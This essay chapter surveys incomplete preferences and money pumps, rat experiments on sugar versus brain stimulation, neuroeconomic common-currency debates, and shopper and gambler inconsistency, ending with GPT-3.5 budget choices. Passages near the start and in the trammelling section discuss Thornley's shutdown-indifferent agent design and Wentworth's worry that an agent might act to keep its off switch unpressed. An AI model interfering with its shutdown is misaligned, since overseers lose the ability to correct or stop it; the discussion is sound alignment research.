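Wentworth and Lorell wrote their argument partly in response to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences in AI safety. Thornley wants to design AI agents that have no preference about when they are shut down, so that they have no reason to interfere with the off switch. If contracts complete an agent's preferences, they would remove the incompleteness that his design relies on.

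Thornley replied in the comments that the vetoes cause the loss, and that an agent can keep its incomplete preferences without using vetoes. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which the agent compares whole sequences of trades. It should rule out any sequence if another available sequence is at least as good on every one of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one, then pick freely from the rest.

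If Nadia knows that both offers are coming, she has four plans. Refusing both leaves Low and High with (0, 0), and accepting both gives them (2, 2), so she rules out refusing both. The plans that accept only one offer give (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and no other plan dominates either of them. She may follow any of the three remaining plans without waste.

The rule doesn't favour what she already has, so she may accept the first offer alone, even though this leaves High worse off than before. This exposes her to a pump that vetoes would have prevented. Suppose she sells two GPU-hours for five staff-hours, and the dealer then offers her 1.9 GPU-hours for the five. She has no preference for or against either trade, so she might make both and end up a tenth of a GPU-hour short. Thornley prevents this with a policy that follows from his rule. An agent that has turned down an option will not later choose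 anything it likes less than that option. Nadia turned down the option of keeping two GPU-hours when she sold them, so she refuses to end up with 1.9.

This policy requires memory but no foresight, and it doesn't help her when both offers are unexpected. She may turn down the first offer, not knowing about the second, and then turn down the second too. She has followed the policy, because her final position is no worse than either result she turned down, but she has missed the two staff-hours. To be sure of getting them, she has to anticipate the second offer. If she had valued a GPU-hour at two staff-hours, she could have accepted each offer as it came without predicting or remembering anything.

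Wentworth raised a similar objection. An agent may think carefully about the future and still not know which trades it will be able to make, and he thinks small decision trees hide this problem. Thornley answered that an agent can plan with probabilities. Suppose Nadia gets the first offer and thinks she has an even chance of getting the second. If she plans to accept every offer she gets, Low's average gain is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and High's is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Refusing every offer gains them nothing, so she still rules it out.

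If the chance of the second offer were below one in three, High would lose on average under this plan. But Nadia could accept the first offer with a probability equal to the chance that the second will come, and always accept the second if it does. When that chance is 10 per cent, both members gain 0.2 on average. This is Wentworth and Lorell's balancing trick again. If Nadia allows herself random plans, she therefore rules out refusing both offers whenever the second has any chance of coming.

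Thornley also asks what would push a short-sighted agent to complete its preferences. If the agent doesn't know it missed a gain, the loss gives it no reason to change, and if it foresees the gain, it can plan for it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer who looks ahead on the agent's behalf might prefer to give it complete preferences, but Thornley points out that a designer who wants gaps in the agent's preferences can leave them in.

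### What Petersen proves

Petersen (2023) states this reply as theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A committee in which every member has a veto is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

His rule builds on one that Richard Bradley proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, an agent discards every option it likes less than some other, and then every option it considers exactly as good as one it has discarded. Petersen's agent applies this to whole plans. At each point, it lists the plans it now finds acceptable, removes any it earlier considered worse than another plan on the list, and picks any one of those left.

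The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, but they can't contain a circle of options in which each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. If no chance events are involved, an agent that meets this condition can't be forced into a sure loss, even if it never looks ahead. To be opportunistic as well, it has to plan. Petersen proves that an agent that follows his rule will reach only undominated results if it knows every choice it will face and where each one leads.

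The result also holds when chance is involved and the agent has probabilities for what may happen. An agent that follows the plan it currently finds best needs one further condition, that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that works backwards from its predicted later choices doesn't need this condition. In all these cases, the agent's preferences stay the same over time, the number of possible plans is finite, and the agent has to remember which plans it previously considered worse than others.

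Petersen also considers agents that face choices they did not foresee. He extends the rule so that the agent never picks something if it knew earlier that it could have had something better. This policy failed to save Nadia when both offers surprised her. Petersen blames such failures on ignorance, and argues in the comments that agents with complete preferences make mistakes in the same kinds of situation.

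Some complete preferences fail on the two offers. Suppose Nadia ranked every result by the smaller of Low's and High's gains. This ranking is complete, but if she didn't look ahead she would refuse both offers, since each would lower her score from 0 to −1. An agent with a fixed exchange rate never ends up with a dominated result here, whatever the rate. The constancy of the rate therefore makes up for Nadia's lack of foresight, and she could have complete preferences without a constant rate.

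Philosophers have reached related conclusions in other ways. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines whether money pumps can show that rational preferences must fit expected utility theory. He requires that the victim know in advance what decision problem it faces, and Thornley's and Petersen's agents use this same knowledge to escape. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* argues that someone who can't compare two options, such as a scuba-diving holiday and a safari, can still choose rationally over a sequence of decisions. *Bracketing Cluelessness* defends a theory of incomplete value against the charge that it recommends giving up value for nothing, again by extending the theory from single choices to sequences.

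In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) examine cases in which slightly improving one option doesn't settle a choice, as when an extra staff-hour doesn't settle Nadia's. They find that such cases need not threaten the possibility of rational choice, and suggest that the cases would do so only if the underlying preferences were complete. *Theory and Decision* has since accepted Petersen's paper *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

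### Does the range survive?

Even if Nadia can avoid waste without completing her preferences, the planning rule might make her act as if she had completed them. Suppose she expects a hundred offers to buy or sell one GPU-hour, at various prices. If her plan turned down a chance to sell at 2.3 staff-hours and a chance to buy at 2.1, she could add both trades and gain 0.2 staff-hours. If it sold at 2.1 and bought at 2.3, she could drop both trades and save 0.2. She also won't sell at a low price while refusing a higher one. Every plan that the rule permits therefore sells above some cut-off and buys below it, like Robert's cut-off for the cost of a life. With many offers, the cut-off is confined to a narrow range, and anyone watching her trade will see a single exchange rate.

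Wentworth made a more general version of this objection to Petersen, who uses "trammelling" for the way repeated choices might complete an agent's preferences. Wentworth said the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent chooses a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences matching that plan.

Petersen replies that we should look at what the agent could have chosen. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and sets off towards one of them at random. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay. Nadia could likewise have chosen any cut-off between 1 and 3, and if she faced the same hundred offers afresh, she might choose a different one. A theory that gave her one exact rate would wrongly predict the same choices both times.

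Petersen and Wentworth agree about most of the behaviour, and each is right about a different question. Petersen is right that Nadia has no settled view of what GPU-hours are worth. But Wentworth is right that an agent that divides resources without waste has to use one rate for everything it plans together. If Nadia can foresee next year's offers, they belong to the same plan and have to fit the same cut-off. She can change her rate without waste only between plans that she couldn't have made together.

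For the shutdown problem, Wentworth is concerned that once an agent has chosen a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, it might act to keep the switch unpressed. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal contains further conditions to prevent this, though in 2023 he had not yet worked out formally how they combine with his own rule.

An outside observer may find it hard to tell whether an agent's preferences have gaps. Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, reports joint work with Daniel Cajueiro on how to test this from choices the researcher can't control. Once they allow incomplete preferences, checking whether the choices fit becomes computationally hard.

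Petersen gives formal results on trammelling in agents that face unexpected choices. If an unexpected choice brings no new possible outcomes, the agent's choice remains as open as before. If it does, the agent may lose some of its freedom, but never all. If the agent's options fall into groups, and it can compare any two options within a group but no two from different groups, then at least as many options remain open as there are groups, however many choices it faces.

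This guarantee suits Thornley's agents, which can compare outcomes with the same shutdown time but not outcomes with different ones. It doesn't cover Nadia, because her options don't fall into such groups. She prefers 31 staff-hours to either 10 GPU-hours or 20 staff-hours, so all three would have to be in one group, but she can't compare the 10 GPU-hours with the 20 staff-hours. For an agent with a range of exchange rates, a large enough amount of one thing always makes up for the loss of another. We can't tell from Petersen's bound how much of that range will remain after a long series of surprises.

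Remembering past trades can by itself narrow the range. Before she traded, Nadia might have given as many as three staff-hours for a GPU-hour. Once she has traded two GPU-hours for five staff-hours, she won't give all five back for fewer than two GPU-hours, so her limit for that trade has fallen to 2.5 staff-hours per GPU-hour.

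## Rats choosing between sugar and brain stimulation: is the scale in the head?

Anyone who watched Nadia trade would see a single exchange rate, even though she has no exact rate in mind. Orderly trade-offs are therefore weak evidence that an agent consults a scale of value. Behaviour that is hard to produce without such a scale would be better evidence, and Shizgal and Conover looked for such behaviour in rats.

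Rats will press a lever just to receive pulses of electricity to certain parts of the brain. When strong stimulation is always available, some will work for it even if they miss their only chance to eat that day. The stimulation meets no bodily need, so it is puzzling that rats value it. To explain this, Shizgal and Conover propose that the electrode acts at a point where the brain has already reduced everything the rat wants to a single quantity.

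### Sugar against current

The main experiments appear in Conover and Shizgal (1994), *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation*. Each rat had an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a tube into its mouth and another out of its stomach. It could touch one empty drinking spout to get a train of electrical pulses, or another to make a pump squirt a fixed dose of concentrated sugar solution into its mouth. The solution drained out through the stomach tube, so the rat didn't fill up. The two tubes made the sugar resemble the stimulation, which a rat gets and consumes in one action and doesn't tire of.

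In each two-minute trial, the rat could choose again two seconds after each reward. The sugar dose stayed the same, but the experimenters changed the number of pulses in each train of stimulation from trial to trial. The rat almost always chose sugar when the trains were short, and chose the stimulation when they were long. One rat, whose results Shizgal and Conover plot, chose the two equally often at about 43 pulses. It would work for trains of 34 or 38 pulses when the sugar pump was off but chose sugar instead when the pump was on, so it wasn't simply taking the stimulation whenever the train was strong enough to work for.

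In the next experiment, one spout delivered the sugar together with a 43-pulse train, and the other delivered stimulation alone. The experimenters had to raise the stimulation to 68 pulses before the same rat would give up this combination, compared with 48 pulses for sugar alone. Five of Shizgal and Conover's six rats preferred the combination to the same stimulation without sugar.

Spurrett describes the compound as worth approximately the sum of its parts. If every pulse were worth the same, the rat should have held out until about 91 pulses (48 + 43). But pulses probably differ in value. Shizgal (1997), in *Neural basis of utility estimation*, reports that the reward grows quickly at first as the stimulation gets stronger, then levels off. If the first 23 pulses are worth nothing and each later pulse is worth one point, the sugar is worth 25 points, the 43-pulse train 20, and a 68-pulse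 train 45, which is exactly the sum. Other assumptions about the first pulses would put the compound above or below the sum. The rat clearly combined the two rewards, but the experiment can't show that it added them exactly.

Other experiments measure how much better one reward is than another. According to the matching law, an animal divides its time between two sources in proportion to their payoffs. A source's payoff is the strength of each reward multiplied by how often rewards come. Suppose a rat spends equal time on strong trains of stimulation that come twice a minute and weak ones that come four times a minute. If the law holds, a strong train is worth two weak ones. Shizgal warns that researchers need to check whether their animals follow the law this strictly.

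### What else could produce these choices?

*Shizgal and Conover's 'Orderly choice' argument and evidence* (2013) reconstructs their inference from two premises. The first is that orderly choice is possible. The second is that it is possible only if the utility of all competing resources is represented on a single dimension. The conclusion is that their utility is represented in that way. The argument is valid, and most of the doubt concerns the second premise.

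A rat could make the same choices with a separate rule for each pair of rewards. It might learn to take the stimulation at 43 pulses or more when the alternative is sugar, and at some higher number when the alternative is the compound. The experiments used few enough rewards for this to be feasible. With ten rewards, the rat would need 45 rules, and whenever one reward got better or worse it would have to revise nine of them, instead of the single value it would change on a scale. This makes a scale more plausible for an animal with many options, but its convenience doesn't show that the rats used one.

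Two further experiments count against the idea that the current just tastes sweet to the rat, so that it was comparing strong sugar with weak sugar. In one, Shizgal and Conover gave rats a diuretic to deplete them of sodium. Salt water then became attractive enough to compete with the stimulation, but the value of the stimulation hardly changed. In the other, they closed the stomach tube, and the rats took in about 30 millilitres of sugar solution in half an hour, a very large meal for a rat. Three rats had preferred sugar plus stimulation to the same stimulation alone. By the end of the session, one had lost that preference and the other two preferred the stimulation alone. The value of the stimulation by itself again stayed roughly the same.

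Green and Rachlin reached a similar conclusion by varying how many lever presses each reward required. In their experiment, which Shizgal describes, rats had a fixed number of presses to divide between two rewards. Food and water were poor substitutes for each other, but brain stimulation was a good substitute for either. This would be odd if the stimulation imitated a particular food.

These results also suggest at what stage the brain puts the two rewards on one scale. If hunger acted on a scale that no longer distinguished sweet from salty, it would make salt water more valuable as well as sugar. The brain therefore has to adjust each taste for the body's needs before it can reduce them to one quantity. A shortage of salt changed the value of salt water but not of the current, as expected if the electrode acts after that adjustment.

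This is much better evidence for a proximal currency, the kind an agent uses in choosing, than orderly choice alone is. But rats on severely restricted food will work for weaker stimulation than usual, which doesn't fit this account, because hunger should act at an earlier stage. Shizgal suggests that severe hunger may make a rat keener to pursue rewards in general, but says this needs more research.

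Even if rats use a single scale, it need not be pleasure, the scale Cabanac proposed. In a later book chapter, Shizgal cites a study in which heroin addicts worked hard for low doses of morphine that they rated at zero for both liking and monetary value. They gave salt water the same ratings but did not work for it. Unless their ratings missed some faint pleasure, something other than felt pleasure directed their choices.

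### One body, one thing at a time

Another argument for a single scale doesn't depend on any experiment. The biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly observed in 1975 that one can always sort an animal's behaviour into mutually exclusive classes. *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* paraphrases this as saying that animals can't do more than one thing at a time. While an animal is feeding, it can't drink or look for a mate. The tendencies towards these activities must therefore meet somewhere between the senses and the muscles. Spurrett traces this "final common path" argument back at least to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, and says that such a bottleneck is supposed to make a unified representation of value more likely.

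An animal can settle conflicts between its tendencies without a single scale of value. Suppose a rat flees whenever it smells a cat, otherwise drinks if it is thirsty, and otherwise eats. It never tries to do two things at once, and it has no exchange rate between food and water. This arrangement is wasteful, since a faint smell of cat would keep a starving rat from its food. But the rat could suffer such waste even if it had two bodies, so the waste doesn't come from its tendencies having to share one body.

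The tendencies could also suppress one another directly. For example, feeding might suppress grooming, grooming suppress drinking, and drinking suppress feeding, each through its own nerve connections. One tendency would prevail in each pair, and the rat would do only one thing at a time. But no single scale could rank all three, because their order is circular, like the preferences of Yudkowsky's pizza eater.

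Ruling out pair-by-pair comparison takes at least three rewards. Shizgal and Conover describe choices between sugar and current, and between salt water and current, but none between sugar and salt water. Suppose that one rat, on one day, found sugar as good as 43 pulses of current and salt water as good as 35. If it used a single scale, it should choose sugar over salt water. If it didn't choose sugar, its brain would be comparing rewards pair by pair.

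The one-body argument does show that everything an animal does uses up time. But Amara and Ben could trade machine-hours one for one without knowing whose work mattered more, and an animal can likewise run out of hours without having a value for each way of using them.

### Values in the human brain

Neuroeconomists have looked for the scale more directly. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that the human brain has a common currency for choice. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) is the newest defence of that view. It reviews brain-imaging studies, particularly of the ventral striatum and the ventral medial prefrontal cortex. These regions become more active as the expected value of an offer rises, and they respond to many kinds of goods, including food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. Their activity also predicts people's choices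 between different kinds of goods, or the rates at which they trade one kind for another.

The third finding matters most, because a region could respond to both food and money without putting them on the same scale. But even a region whose activity predicts exchange rates may not be where the brain makes the comparison. An ordinary brain scan averages over many neurons, so separate groups of neurons for food and money could look like one signal.

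It also matters which options the signal tracks. *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions* reports that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex followed the value of the decision people were about to make, whether to accept an offer or explore further. This suggests a general signal of value. But if the signal represents only the option the person is about to choose, it can't be the whole comparison, which also requires the value of the rejected option. The rat experiments have an advantage here because the experimenters put the signal into the brain and watched the choices change.

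Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against the common currency in 2021. Sripada sets out their objections and those of other critics. One objection is that people mostly choose by rules of thumb, because working out the value of every option would take too much effort. Another is that the brain has many systems for guiding action, which work on different principles and may share no measure of value. Critics also point out that people's preferences change with apparently irrelevant features of the situation.

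Hayden and Niv's most interesting objection comes from machine learning, where algorithms called *policy gradient* methods adjust an agent's tendencies to act without estimating what each action is worth. There is evidence that the human brain does something similar. Suppose a rat can visit a patch with four units of food, or one with a single unit of food and two of water. Its brain counts a unit of water as two of food, so the visits are worth 4 and 5. At first the rat visits each patch half the time, for an average reward of 4.5. A visit to the second patch beats that average and makes the rat slightly more likely to go there again, while a visit to the first falls short and makes it slightly less likely to return. Eventually it nearly always goes to the second patch.

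The rat now has a strong tendency, but the tendency doesn't contain the exchange rate, because it would have been much the same if the second patch had been worth 50. Hayden and Niv give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where the best policy is to play each move a third of the time, and those thirds are frequencies rather than values.

Sripada replies that the best policy is by definition the one with the highest expected value, so learning it means learning something about value. This is true, but it isn't enough for a common currency by his own definition, which requires the scale to represent how much better one option is than another. He argues more convincingly that each adjustment depends on the total reward the agent received, which is a single number. Food and water therefore did have to be valued on one scale, but this happened while the rat was learning.

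But the reply gives up part of the original claim, because the trained rat no longer needs a proximal currency when it chooses. If water suddenly lost value because the rat was no longer thirsty, a rat that consulted a scale could switch to the first patch at once, while one with only a trained tendency would keep going to the second until it learned to switch. The rats with closed stomach tubes changed their preferences within half an hour, but they were tasting the sugar all that time, so they may have been learning quickly instead of consulting a scale.

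Sripada also proposes that when several systems compete to guide action, the brain can use value to choose between the systems even if it doesn't use value to compare the options themselves. He distinguishes a scale in the brain from the consistent preferences that economists assume. Finding such a scale would not show that a person's exchange rates are consistent, because irrelevant features could still affect the values the brain assigns to options.

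By 2026, defenders of the common currency claimed less than Shizgal and Conover, who said that all competing resources must share one dimension. Sripada expects the model to apply widely, with possible exceptions, and accepts that strong evidence of fixed rules or mere rankings in some area would refute it there. I think this is a better position, but it is harder to test, because a critic who finds no scale at the moment of choice must now also look for one in earlier learning and in the competition between systems.

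### What a hungry bird should risk

McNamara and Houston proposed a common currency without making any claim about the brain. Spurrett explains that they thought behavioural ecology had succeeded mainly with restricted currencies, such as an animal's net rate of energy intake. We can use such a measure to rank two feeding sites, but not to work out how much danger a meal is worth. For that, we have to express the danger and the meal in terms of their effect on the animal's expected future reproduction.

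Suppose a male songbird has one afternoon left before a cold night. His chance of surviving the night is 50 per cent with one unit of fat, 80 per cent with two, 95 per cent with three and 100 per cent with four. If he survives, he can expect to father two more young. He can spend the afternoon in one of three ways:

- Hiding is safe and leaves his fat unchanged.
- Feeding in the open adds one unit of fat.
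- Singing for a mate adds 0.25 young on average, whatever happens to him afterwards.

Feeding and singing each carry a 10 per cent risk that a hawk kills him. The table gives the number of young he can expect from each choice. For example, if he has one unit of fat and feeds, he has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the night with two units. Two units are worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 young, so feeding is worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44 young.

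| Units of fat | Hide | Feed | Sing | Highest risk worth taking for a unit of fat, compared with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 15.8% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.96 | 5.0% |

To calculate the last column, let *V*(*x*) be the number of young he can expect if he reaches the night with *x* units of fat, and let *m* be the risk of feeding. Feeding is better than hiding when

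(1 − *m*)*V*(*x* + 1) > *V*(*x*), or *m* < 1 − *V*(*x*)/*V*(*x* + 1).

The lean bird should accept over seven times as much risk for a unit of fat as the fat bird, partly because the unit raises his expected number of young by 0.6 and the fat bird's by only 0.1. The fat bird also has more to lose if the hawk catches him. The risk a bird should take for food therefore changes with every meal, even though the birds' objective stays the same. The amount Ingrid would give up for a page changed in the same way, and a single formula determined it.

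A bird can make the best choice in every row of the table by following the rule "feed with one or two units of fat, and sing with three", without representing any of this. But if the risk rises to 20 per cent, a bird with one unit should still feed while birds with two or three should hide, so the bird needs a second rule. The more the circumstances vary, the more rules the bird needs, and the more useful it becomes to weigh danger against food directly.

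Natural selection can supply ready-made rules only for situations that an animal's ancestors met often. No rat's ancestors had to choose between sugar and an electric current, so the rats in these experiments must either have learned how to choose during training or have valued both rewards on a scale they already had.

If the rats had such a scale, it was not fitness itself. A fitness currency covers some things that rewards can't change. Spurrett's example is the number of eggs a bird lays, which in many species is close to the number that maximises the parents' lifetime reproduction. There is little reason to think that rewarding a bird would make it lay more. An animal's own scale can also include things that do nothing for its fitness. Shizgal and Conover treat utility as an animal's estimate of what something will contribute to its fitness. A rat that gives up its only daily meal for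 electrical stimulation gets that estimate badly wrong, even though its choices may fit a single scale perfectly.

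## Shoppers, gamblers and language models: how inconsistent real choosers are and what it costs

Alice and Nadia are invented traders whose exchange rates conflict by as much as the examples required. Economists have measured how much real people's choices conflict and put a price on the conflict. Shopping records suit this well because each change in prices gives more evidence of how much of one food a household will give up for another.

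### Two baskets that contradict each other

Suppose Rosa buys only cereal and coffee, and always wants more of both.

| | Price of cereal | Price of coffee | What Rosa buys | What she pays | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $1 | $2 | 2 cereal, 4 coffee | $10 | $9 |
| April | $2 | $1 | 5 cereal, 2 coffee | $12 | $8 |

In March she could have bought April's basket and had a dollar left for more food, so she must prefer March's. But in April she could have bought March's basket and had four dollars left, so she must also prefer April's, and no utility function can rank each basket above the other.

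The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out contradictions like this one, as well as cycles of three or more baskets. Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a household's purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits them all. But the test is pass-or-fail, so it doesn't distinguish trivial failures from serious ones. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) measure the severity of a failure by how much money a dealer could extract from the household.

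Suppose the prices keep alternating. A dealer could buy April's basket at March prices for $9 and March's basket at April prices for $8, then sell Rosa each one in the month she wants it. He would collect $22 for food that cost him $17. The *money pump index* is his profit as a share of her spending, here $5 out of $22, or 23 per cent. Echenique and colleagues treat the dealer as fictional. Rosa could keep the $5 herself by buying each basket in the other month, as long as she doesn't mind when she eats them.

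*Afriat's efficiency index* measures how much waste we have to overlook before the contradiction disappears. Rosa could have saved 10 per cent in March and a third in April. If we ignore savings of up to 10 per cent, her March purchase no longer reveals a preference, so it doesn't conflict with her April purchase. Her index is therefore 0.9. In general, we count a basket *x*, bought at prices *p*, as preferred to a basket *y* only if *e*(*p* · *x*) ≥ *p* · *y*. The index is the highest *e* below which no contradictions remain, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

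Afriat's index depends only on the weakest link in a circle, whereas the money pump index adds up all the links, so the two can differ widely. In one of Echenique and colleagues' examples, with numbers filled in, a shopper buys three baskets for 10 cents, 10 cents and a dollar. At each 10-cent purchase, the next basket in the circle would have cost the same, but when she spent the dollar, she could have bought the first basket for a cent. A dealer could take 99 cents of her $1.20. Yet Afriat's index gives her a perfect 1, because the slightest tolerance breaks the circle at either of the 10-cent purchases.

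### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues applied both measures to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery shops in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the purchases by brand and into 26 four-week periods, giving 325 pairs of periods per household. They found that 395 households contradicted themselves in at least one pair, and checking longer circles added only one more. They stopped at circles of four periods because 26 periods can form about 4 × 10²⁵ circles. In a comment on this paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that even the average index is computationally hard to calculate for large datasets.

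Four households in five fail the test, but not by much. The money pump index averaged about 6 per cent, or $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213. Afriat's index averaged about 0.97. Contradictions were also rare, averaging three pairs out of 325 in households that had any. If those three pairs involved six different periods, undoing all of them would have saved the household about 1.4 per cent of its food spending over the two years.

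Some of this inconsistency may come from errors in the data. The researchers used shelf prices, but some customers paid less with coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for price errors as large as the variation in coupon discounts, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. Their test is lenient by design, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before even 5 per cent of the contradictions could no longer be explained by them.

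Changing tastes could also produce contradictions. If a household likes ice cream more in summer, its summer and winter purchases may not fit a single utility function. Echenique and colleagues tested for this by comparing ice cream with all other food. The index was 1.5 per cent between summer and winter and 2.2 per cent between winter and spring, so they found no sign of a seasonal change in tastes. But they point out that shops tend to lower prices when demand peaks, which could hide such a change.

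Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided the same budgets among products at random. In an average run, only three or four of the 494 simulated households contradicted themselves, compared with 396 of the real ones. This is probably because random shares of many products average out, so a random shopper's baskets differ mainly in size, and a much larger basket costs more at either month's prices. Whatever the reason, a shopper can pass this test without having any preferences, so a consistent record is weak evidence of a scale of value, even of an ultimate one that only describes behaviour.

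A shopper can also waste money without contradicting herself. Suppose Rosa buys only coffee. She buys ten packs at $2 each in a month when she has plenty of cash, and five packs at $1 each in a month when she is short. Both purchases fit a preference for more coffee, but she could have bought the fifteen packs for $20 instead of $25 by buying ten at $1 and five at $2. If coffee keeps and she can move money between months, she can avoid this waste only if a dollar is worth the same to her in both, just as Robert had to use one ratio in both of his hospitals. Echenique and colleagues assume in their statistical test that an extra dollar has the same value at every purchase. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of the money pump, each characterising a different notion of utility maximisation.

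### Selling a ticket for $240 and buying it back for $250

The same gap appears when people choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to imagine that they faced two decisions at once, and to read both before choosing:

- Take $240 for certain, or a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000.
- Lose $750 for certain, or take a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

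In the decision about gains, 84 per cent took the certain $240, and in the one about losses, 87 per cent took the gamble. Seventy-three per cent chose both the certain gain and the risky loss, while only 3 per cent chose the opposite pair. The table adds up the results.

| Pair of choices | 25 per cent chance | 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain and risky loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
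| Risky gain and certain loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The popular pair is $10 worse whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two totals to another 86 students, all of them chose the better one.

The mistake is a conflict between exchange rates for the same ticket, a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. In the decision about gains, most students preferred $240 to the ticket. In the decision about losses, most preferred the gamble to a sure loss of $750. Losing $750 is the same as losing $1,000 and getting $250 back, and the gamble is the same as losing $1,000 and getting the ticket, so most students also preferred the ticket to $250.

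Tversky and Kahneman explain the pattern with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risks. People compare results with their starting point, and each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Gaining $240 therefore feels more than 24 per cent as good as gaining $1,000, which favours the certain gain. Losing $750 feels more than 75 per cent as bad as losing $1,000, which favours the gamble.

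Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in London with mostly student participants, dividing the amounts by 100 and stating them in pounds. They paid some participants according to their choices. They also asked a representative sample of Americans a hypothetical version with the original amounts.

| Experiment | Chose the worse pair when deciding separately | Chose it when shown the totals |
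|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, hypothetical dollars | 73% of 150 | 0% of 86 |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, real pounds | 28% of 53 | 0% of 45 |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, American survey | 66% of 88 | 6% of 86 |

The lower rate in London seems to be due more to the small amounts than to the real payments. When the London participants made the same choices for the same small amounts without real payment, 34 per cent chose the worse pair, which is not significantly different from the 28 per cent who chose it when paid. When the hypothetical amounts were a hundred times larger, 54 per cent chose it.

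The survey also included three new pairs of decisions, in which the worse pair of choices paid $50 or $75 less on average than the better one. Between 40 and 50 per cent of people chose the worse pair when they made the two decisions separately. In one of the three cases, 29 per cent still chose it after seeing the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this. Mathematical skill made no significant difference to how often people chose a worse pair.

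### One utility function, used twice

Under prospect theory, the students are averse to risk in one decision and attracted to it in the other. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that even someone with a single, sensible utility function, who doesn't switch in this way, can incur losses like the students' $10.

Suppose Karim is averse to risk at every level and values an amount of money by its square root. A lottery ticket gives him an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its average utility is (√100 + √0)/2 = 5, so he values it the same as a certain $25. He now faces two unrelated decisions and makes each by itself:

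- He can have $26 for certain or the ticket. He takes the $26.
- He can have $348 for certain, or $300 and a separate ticket of the same kind. The average utility of $300 or $400 is about 18.66, the same as that of a certain $348.20, so he takes the $300 and the ticket.

The chooser ends up with an even chance of $326 or $426. The opposite choices would have given him an even chance of $348 or $448, so he has lost $22 whatever happens, although he applied the same utility function correctly both times. He values a ticket at $25 when the decision offers nothing else and at about $48 when it also offers $300, so he sold one ticket for $26 and bought another for $48.

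The theorem covers anyone who wants more money, judges each decision by itself and can name a sure amount that is as good as any given gamble. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome of a gamble may change the difference between its average payout and that sure amount. If the change is more than *d* for some gamble, there is a pair of independent decisions in which the person gives up *d* for certain. Rabin and Weizsäcker also prove that people who mostly consider the total but give a little weight to each decision by itself can still choose a dominated pair.

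The exception is *constant absolute risk aversion*, under which an amount *x* has utility −*e*^(−*rx*) for some fixed *r*. Adding a sum *c* to every outcome multiplies every utility by the same number, *e*^(−*rc*), so it never changes which option is best. If *r* is 0.01 per dollar, Karim's ticket is worth about $38 to him whether or not it comes with another $300, so he can make his two decisions separately and lose nothing. People who don't care about risk also lose nothing by deciding separately, since they value every gamble at its average payoff.

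This protection works only if the gambles are independent. Suppose Karim has constant risk aversion and owns two tickets on the same coin toss. One pays $100 if the coin lands heads, and the other pays $100 if it lands tails. He judges each ticket by itself and sells it for $39, $1 more than he thinks it is worth. Together the tickets guaranteed him $100, and he has sold them for $78. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that anyone who judges decisions separately and isn't neutral towards risk can lose money this way, which follows from de Finetti's theorem about betting odds.

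Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that about 89 per cent of people in the survey considered each decision separately. This estimate assumes that everyone has the same utility function, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. A cruder calculation lets preferences vary freely. By this calculation, people who combined their decisions and preferred more money could have made at most a third of the choices in two of the survey groups. Someone with the utility function that best fits the survey could lose $183 in a single pair of decisions involving gains and losses of up to a couple of thousand dollars. How much people lose in practice depends on the decisions they face.

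Karim's case shows that a single scale is not enough to prevent waste. He has one unchanging objective, the middle reading of the common-currency argument, and consults it every time. He still wastes money because the value of a ticket depends on what else he will have, and he leaves his other decision out of the calculation. To avoid this, he has to either combine his decisions or put the same price on a ticket in each of them. A fixed exchange rate protected Nadia in the same way when she received two unexpected offers.

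Adding up two decisions is easy, but few of the students did it, even when both were on the same page. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people also make many real decisions separately, and that they could not solve harder problems, such as choosing a set of investments, without computational aids.

### Asking a language model what it prefers

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 four sets of 25 decisions about dividing a budget, one set each on risk, time, other people and food. Afriat's index averaged above 0.997 in every set, higher than for people in comparable experiments.

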